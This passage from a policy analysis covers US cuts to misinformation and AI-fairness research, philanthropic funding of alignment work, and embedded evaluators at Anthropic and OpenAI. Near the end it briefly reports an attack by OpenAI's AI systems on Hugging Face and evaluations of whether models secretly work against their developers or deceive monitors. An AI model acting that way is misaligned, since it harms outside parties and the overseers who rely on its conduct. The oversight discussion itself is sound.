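A court injunction in June 2025 restored some of the grants, but in November another judge let the administration proceed with cuts of more than $1 billion. Researchers at an event covered by AIP, a physics organization, did not know whether they would ever get their money back. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross 2026) reports that outright cancellations had become rare by May 2026, but new grants had "slowed to a trickle." The slowdown may do more lasting damage, because a count of canceled grants leaves out the projects that NSF never funded.

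Ross also describes a newer method that is closer to a security measure. In April 2026, NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, over claims that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The disclosure rule covers researchers' foreign ties, whatever they study, and NSF applied it a year after it began canceling misinformation grants.

### NIST's partner agreements

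In March 2025 the standards agency NIST sent a new agreement to members of the AI Safety Institute's research consortium, a group of universities, companies and nonprofits. Wired reported that NIST had dropped "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted members to contribute, and instead asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias." NIST also dropped a request for tools to trace the origin of digital content and label synthetic media.

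The change of wording saved no money, so cost-cutting cannot explain it. Security explains it only partly at best, because the agreement put more emphasis on America's competitive position but gave no security reason for abandoning fairness. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, traced the pressure on NIST's scientists and their partners to President Trump's directive against "ideological bias" in AI.

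In July, Trump signed an order that barred federal agencies from buying chatbots with partisan bias, which it defined to include diversity, equity and inclusion. According to WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*, the White House also planned to remove references to diversity, climate change and misinformation from federal guidelines on AI safety.

The July order called these ideas "an existential threat to reliable AI." Stritzel would recognize this as the "grammar" of security, since it claims that something's survival is at stake. But the alleged threat was to the reliability of software, and the remedy was a purchasing rule. Trump was using the language of security in a much older argument about diversity.

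In May 2026 NIST removed "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and reorganized it into six groups. FedScoop attributed the change to the administration's AI Action Plan and saw it as part of a continuing move away from safety. One of the groups still covers some of the old subjects. It works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive data and faulty reasoning in language models, and aims to help intelligence analysts use these models with confidence.

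Another group will develop tools for assessing AI's risks and effects, and NIST restarted a group on chemical and biological security. A connection to security therefore helped some work continue after political pressure had weakened the rest.

The new agreements also require members to use only NIST's wording when describing the consortium publicly, and to send NIST drafts of outside pieces such as opinion articles for clearance, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*. These rules could discourage members from criticizing the consortium's direction, though they cover publicity and do not classify research results.

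### Election teams and CISA

The government also closed teams that countered foreign attempts to influence Americans. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, citing "more pressing priorities" and the risk of "weaponization." In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation and accused its predecessor of censorship. These teams worked against foreign adversaries, so a national security framing should have protected them. CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* reports that the government has cut thousands of workers whose job was to keep elections secure.

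CISA, which protects civilian networks and infrastructure, is the best test of the security explanation because it does so much besides election work. In 2020 it also worked with technology companies to stop the spread of false claims, and the president and many of his allies resented this.

*Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported in April that the administration planned to remove about 1,300 people from the agency. By June roughly 1,000 had left, nearly a third of the staff, according to *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025). Some had resigned rather than been fired.

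The White House also asked Congress to cut CISA's budget by $491 million for fiscal 2026, partly to end its work on misinformation, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Congress resisted, and the proposed cut shrank to between $130 million and $300 million, according to Government Executive (2026). In April 2026 the administration asked for a larger cut of $707 million, arguing that CISA had been "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems" (White House, 2026).

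CISA's misinformation work was too small to explain the size of the proposed cut. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, pointed out that the agency had spent only $2 million on it in fiscal 2023, equal to 0.3 percent of the proposed cut. CISA said it had ended the work before Trump returned to office, and CyberScoop found that the White House had reused the previous year's wording to demand the end of programs that no longer existed.

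Much of the cut would come from ordinary security work. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) reports that the plan would eliminate more than 200 positions in a program that inspects high-risk chemical facilities. About $300 million of work on weapons of mass destruction would move into CISA from elsewhere in its department, so the agency's total budget might shrink by less than $707 million.

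A defender of the security explanation could reply that this administration cares about the military and the border, and sees CISA as part of the civilian bureaucracy. The budget requests partly support this. White House (2025) proposed cutting non-defense spending by $163 billion while increasing spending on defense and border security, and the next year's request would raise defense spending to $1.5 trillion. But the request also proposed ending a program to prevent terrorism and targeted violence because, it said, officials had used the program against Americans exercising their right to free speech, which suggests that an association with policing speech was enough to make security programs targets for cuts.

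The closest case to a direct transfer is at the Pentagon. The White House says the department cut more than $1.6 billion from diversity programs and other policies it called "woke," then spent the savings on its own priorities. If some of that money had paid for research on fairness in AI, k for that part would be 1. But most of the examples given are offices, training and climate programs, and the department would have had the same political reasons to cut them even if nobody had treated AI as a security matter.

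| Cut | Date | Main reason given | Did money move to security work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter trust-and-safety staff | From late 2022 | Company finances | No |
| FBI foreign influence team | February 2025 | Other priorities, "weaponization" | Possibly, within the FBI |
| NIST fairness and safety terms | March 2025 | "Ideological bias" | No money involved |
| NSF misinformation grants | From April 2025 | Free speech, efficient spending | No evidence of it |
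| CISA staff and programs | From early 2025 | Censorship, waste | No evidence of it |

Cost-cutting was a real motive in some of these cases. Fortune reported that in February 2025 the administration was preparing to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The plan would have cut more than half of the staff managing incentives for domestic chip production, although both parties regarded chips as vital to national security.

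CISA's staffing prospects began to improve as alarm about AI grew. In late June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, promised to fill about 600 jobs there. By September about 250 new employees were waiting for security clearances, according to Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*. Nick Andersen, the acting director, called the AI threat a game changer and prioritized hiring for cybersecurity, infrastructure and emergency communications. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, notes that the administration's budget request would still eliminate nearly 900 positions. Security concerns may therefore bring back some of CISA's technical staff, but the administration has shown no interest in restoring the agency's work on misinformation.

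### Child safety and AI companions

While misinformation research shrank, trust-and-safety work on protecting minors from chatbots grew. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters and companions, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the Constitution protected its chatbots' output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument so early in the case and let most of the claims proceed. Another family sued OpenAI in August over the death of a 16-year-old. In November Character.AI stopped allowing minors to have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

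State governments acted as well. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned that they would hold AI companies responsible for harming children. New York began requiring AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. A California law that took effect in January 2026 has similar rules and lets injured users sue. From July 2027, the law will also require companies to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services, which will give researchers data that no company had to provide before.

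The federal government also addressed civilian harms from AI. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. Congress had already passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. When Trump moved against state AI laws in December, he exempted child safety laws from those he wanted Congress to override.

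The growth in child-safety work is strong evidence about what caused the cuts, because the same administration was in power and was placing more emphasis on security throughout. Protecting teenagers from companion chatbots that encourage their despair involves no foreign enemy and is of little use to a defense ministry. If security framing had been crowding out all such work, child safety should have suffered along with misinformation research. It grew because parents, judges and politicians of both parties supported it, while Republicans had come to see misinformation research as censorship.

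Some of the new activity also restricts what chatbots can say to users, so opposition to speech controls was selective. Britain was also selective, keeping child abuse images on its institute's agenda but dropping bias.

But this growth does not replace what researchers lost. Most of it is in legal duties and investigations, and a regulator can collect a company's internal tests without publishing them. A university team that lost an NSF grant to study deepfakes gains nothing from a lawsuit over a companion chatbot unless the case makes useful documents public.

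### Cause and later justification

The June 2026 order probably contributed almost nothing to the loss of misinformation and fairness research, because C0 for this research was already low by then. The administration had canceled misinformation grants to protect free speech, and would have been unlikely to restore them even if it had never worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks. Comparing 2021 with 2026 can easily mislead, because support for this research fell sharply over the same period that talk of AI as a security threat grew.

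Security framing more plausibly explains what happened next. It gives officials a neutral-sounding reason to leave bias out of a new mandate, as with the American testing center, and it favors the parts of the old work that an intelligence agency can use. Its effect would be easier to judge under a later administration that had no objection to misinformation research. If that administration restored the grants, it would show that the 2025 losses were mainly political. Security framing would have made a political cut permanent if the administration left the grants unfunded because they did nothing for national security.

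## Alignment research outside government: who pays and who hires

Alignment researchers get most of their money from foundations and AI companies, so officials who want to steer them toward national security have little funding to withdraw. Many misinformation researchers, by contrast, depended on public grants and lost a great deal when the National Science Foundation turned against their subject. Officials can still influence alignment researchers through who gets access to the best models.

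### How the money divides

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated online digest, estimates what eleven donors gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. These are the seven largest:

| Donor | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
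| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | **535** | **1,770** |

The 2026 figures are rough. Longview's is based on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first, and the OpenAI Foundation's is a guess from its plan to give $1 billion across all causes. Some grants pass through two donors and are counted twice. The totals cover policy work, training programs and conferences as well as research.

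Governments spend far less than the seven donors. By Transformer's figures, the American testing center and the British institute together have about $105 million for 2026, about 6 percent of what they and the donors expect to spend. If only a third of the donors' money goes to technical research and testing, the governments' share of spending on that work rises to 15 percent. These figures leave out smaller national programs and defense research.

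AI companies don't publish what they spend on alignment. If, for illustration, they employed 300 safety researchers at $1 million each, governments' share of funding would fall from 15 percent to about 11 percent. Universities mostly spend grants from other funders, so counting them as a separate source would double-count that money.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of 323 events in the field's history, concludes instead that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It lists $159 million from Britain's institute, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA and $36.5 million from Canada. But it probably misses a lot of private money, because it counts only grants it could itemize. Its total from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026 is $335 million, and the Bulletin estimates that Coefficient Giving alone gave more than that in 2025.

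Staff numbers are no more precise. The field had roughly 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, about 600 of them in technical research. The British and American institutes together probably have no more than 130 employees, or about 12 percent of the 2025 total. The true share is probably lower, because the field has since grown and many company engineers work on safety part-time.

If the US and UK governments closed their institutes, alignment research would lose about as much money as it would if Coefficient Giving cut its planned 2026 giving by a tenth. The field is therefore more vulnerable to a change in that foundation's priorities than to a change in how either government frames AI safety.

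Donors are on course to more than triple their giving to AI safety, even though governments have taken an interest in it. There is little sign that talk of national security persuaded them to give more. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the big donors other than the OpenAI Foundation have been in the field for a long time, and the growing prominence of AI has not yet brought in many new ones.

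### The Resolution grant

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, and several colleagues launched a nonprofit called Resolution. They want better reasons to believe that models which behave well in tests will also behave well in situations their developers can't control, such as months-long tasks. They plan to have AI models do much of the mathematics and run many of the experiments, while experienced researchers choose the problems and look for mistakes.

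The next month Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet." According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

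The unconditional part of the grant would pay for the American testing center for about seven years at its 2026 budget of $15 million, or almost eleven years at its regular appropriation of $10 million. Resolution has not said how long the grant should last. Spread over three years, the grant would come to $36 million a year without the conditional money and $53 million with it, or 2.4 to 3.6 times the center's 2026 budget.

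This comparison shows that Congress's decisions about the center have little effect on the total amount of alignment research. The bill that would raise the center's budget to $20 million would add less in ten years than Coefficient promised in six weeks. But the center and Resolution do different jobs, so one couldn't necessarily replace the other. The center can test models in classified facilities and work with intelligence agencies, while Resolution will do long-term research that the center has neither the staff nor the mandate for.

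### Where researchers go

Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the British institute. Two other founders also came from the institute's alignment team, and more of their colleagues are due to follow. The rest of the founding team came from Timaeus, an alignment nonprofit. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had earlier given up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research there.

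These researchers left a government body with "security" in its name for Resolution, a civilian nonprofit that intends to publish openly by default, after checking whether the results could be misused. If security framing were pulling alignment researchers into defense work, they would more likely be moving in the opposite direction. The institute may have helped create Resolution, which says that earlier work between the institute's alignment team and Timaeus was one reason the two groups joined forces.

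In their launch post, the founders cite the need for a large organization and the chance to automate research as reasons for leaving, and they never blame the institute's security focus. Money may have mattered too. The institute caps most salaries, while Resolution promises pay "well above nonprofit and academic norms," though without the company shares that AI developers offer. The move helps open research, but it could leave the British government with fewer people able to judge a company's claims about alignment.

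Resolution's hiring may also be a loss for other nonprofits. It wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, equal to 7 to 13 percent of the people who did technical safety research in 2025. It admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may be worsening the shortage. Goolsbee's finding that defense money raised scientists' pay also applies to foundation money, so not every wage increase in alignment is a sign of security spending.

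Beginners are much easier to find than senior researchers. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people will probably complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, but Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. A security agency could therefore do more damage to civilian work by recruiting ten senior alignment researchers than by recruiting fifty recent fellows.

Companies probably compete more strongly than security agencies for alignment researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. That price is more than 300 times the American testing center's annual budget.

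Nobody seems to have counted the researchers who have moved from alignment to cybersecurity or biosecurity. Such moves would also be hard to interpret, because someone who studies whether a model can deceive its monitors may do nearly the same work under a cybersecurity title.

Citizenship rules limit movement into government. US security clearances normally go only to citizens, so many foreign researchers can't take part in classified testing. This protects some civilian teams from losing staff to security agencies, but also keeps those researchers from seeing the evidence behind official decisions.

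The rules can affect private researchers too. Resolution has staff in London and Melbourne, and an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could stop them from using the models they need. The founders anticipated something like this in their launch post, where they warned that AI companies may share their best models only with groups that have strong security, or may be unable to share them at all if someone else has a say in who gets access. They consider this a reason to build one large organization, which, unlike a three-person team, can spread the cost of security over many projects.

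### Have donors turned toward security?

The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest example of a donor interested in security. Its AI resilience program covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. If half of its expected $250 million went to biosecurity and cybersecurity, that $125 million would exceed what the British and American institutes spend together. But the foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, so the money would not come from an existing alignment budget.

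The older donors have mostly kept to other priorities. Coefficient Giving's open calls support training programs and people changing careers to work on catastrophic risks. Macroscopic works on misuse, cooperation between AI systems, and AI welfare. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants speed limits and off-switches for AI. To show that donors had changed direction, someone would have to compare these calls with those from before 2025 and sort the projects by content.

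Funders' names can be misleading. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the Center for Security and Emerging Technology among the backers of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit. The center is a research group at Georgetown University, not a defense body, and Open Philanthropy helped found it with $55 million in 2019.

OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution to the British institute's Alignment Project is just as hard to classify. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the purpose as reducing "safety and security risks from misaligned AI." The government institute helps distribute the company's money to independent researchers, who spend it on alignment.

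### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

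In September 2026, Anthropic promised evaluators deeper access. On October 15, it announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun working inside the company. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove sensitive information.

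METR published its first report under this arrangement on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the report for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no money from Anthropic but did get free use of its models.

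Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

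Earlier in 2026 METR had examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* said that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Two reports are too few to establish a pattern, but an evaluator with more access to a company's secrets will probably have more information that it must leave out of its reports.

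OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the evaluators will study how the company's models behave during training and internal use.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, two public reports |
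| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, one public report |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

The agreements protect the evaluators in some ways. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unflattering. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce) says Transluce will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and give an uncut report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

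But Transluce and Apollo also face serious restrictions on what they can publish. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, yet it can't publish anything about that model. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says it isn't getting that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programs exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

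### Can they replace public testing?

Embedded evaluators make up for part of what the public lost when the American testing center paused its public assessments in June. METR's November report covered a leading American developer, and the center is not known to have published anything about one since the pause. Embedded evaluators can also study training and internal use, which a government test shortly before release would miss.

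Their work at OpenAI, though, is mostly about alignment and monitoring, while the government's tests concentrate on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic does work with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, but nonprofits can't compare a model's answers with classified intelligence about weapons.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and the two organizations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

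The criticism about independence is fair, but the one about authority applies to the American center too, since companies don't have to listen to it either. A government tester has an advantage only if officials let it publish or if they act on what it finds.

National security may have contributed to these programs. Both companies link them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI developers pledged to work with outside evaluators. If that pledge was decisive, the administration expanded civilian evaluation without spending anything, and k would not show it. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also cites the growing power of its models and a wish for public accountability, and Altman made his promise after the Hugging Face attack. Each company also had an interest in matching the other.

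Company secrecy can harm open research as much as government secrecy can. Anthropic cut METR's evidence to keep it from competitors, so a researcher who wants to reproduce METR's analysis is no better off than if an intelligence agency had classified the evidence. Transluce acknowledges this limit, saying embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight."

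Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). It would accredit evaluators, collect fees from participating companies, and assign evaluators to companies. A developer could then no longer choose its own evaluator or threaten to take its business elsewhere. For the public to benefit fully, the clearinghouse would also need rules on what a company may remove from a report, and someone other than the company to apply them.
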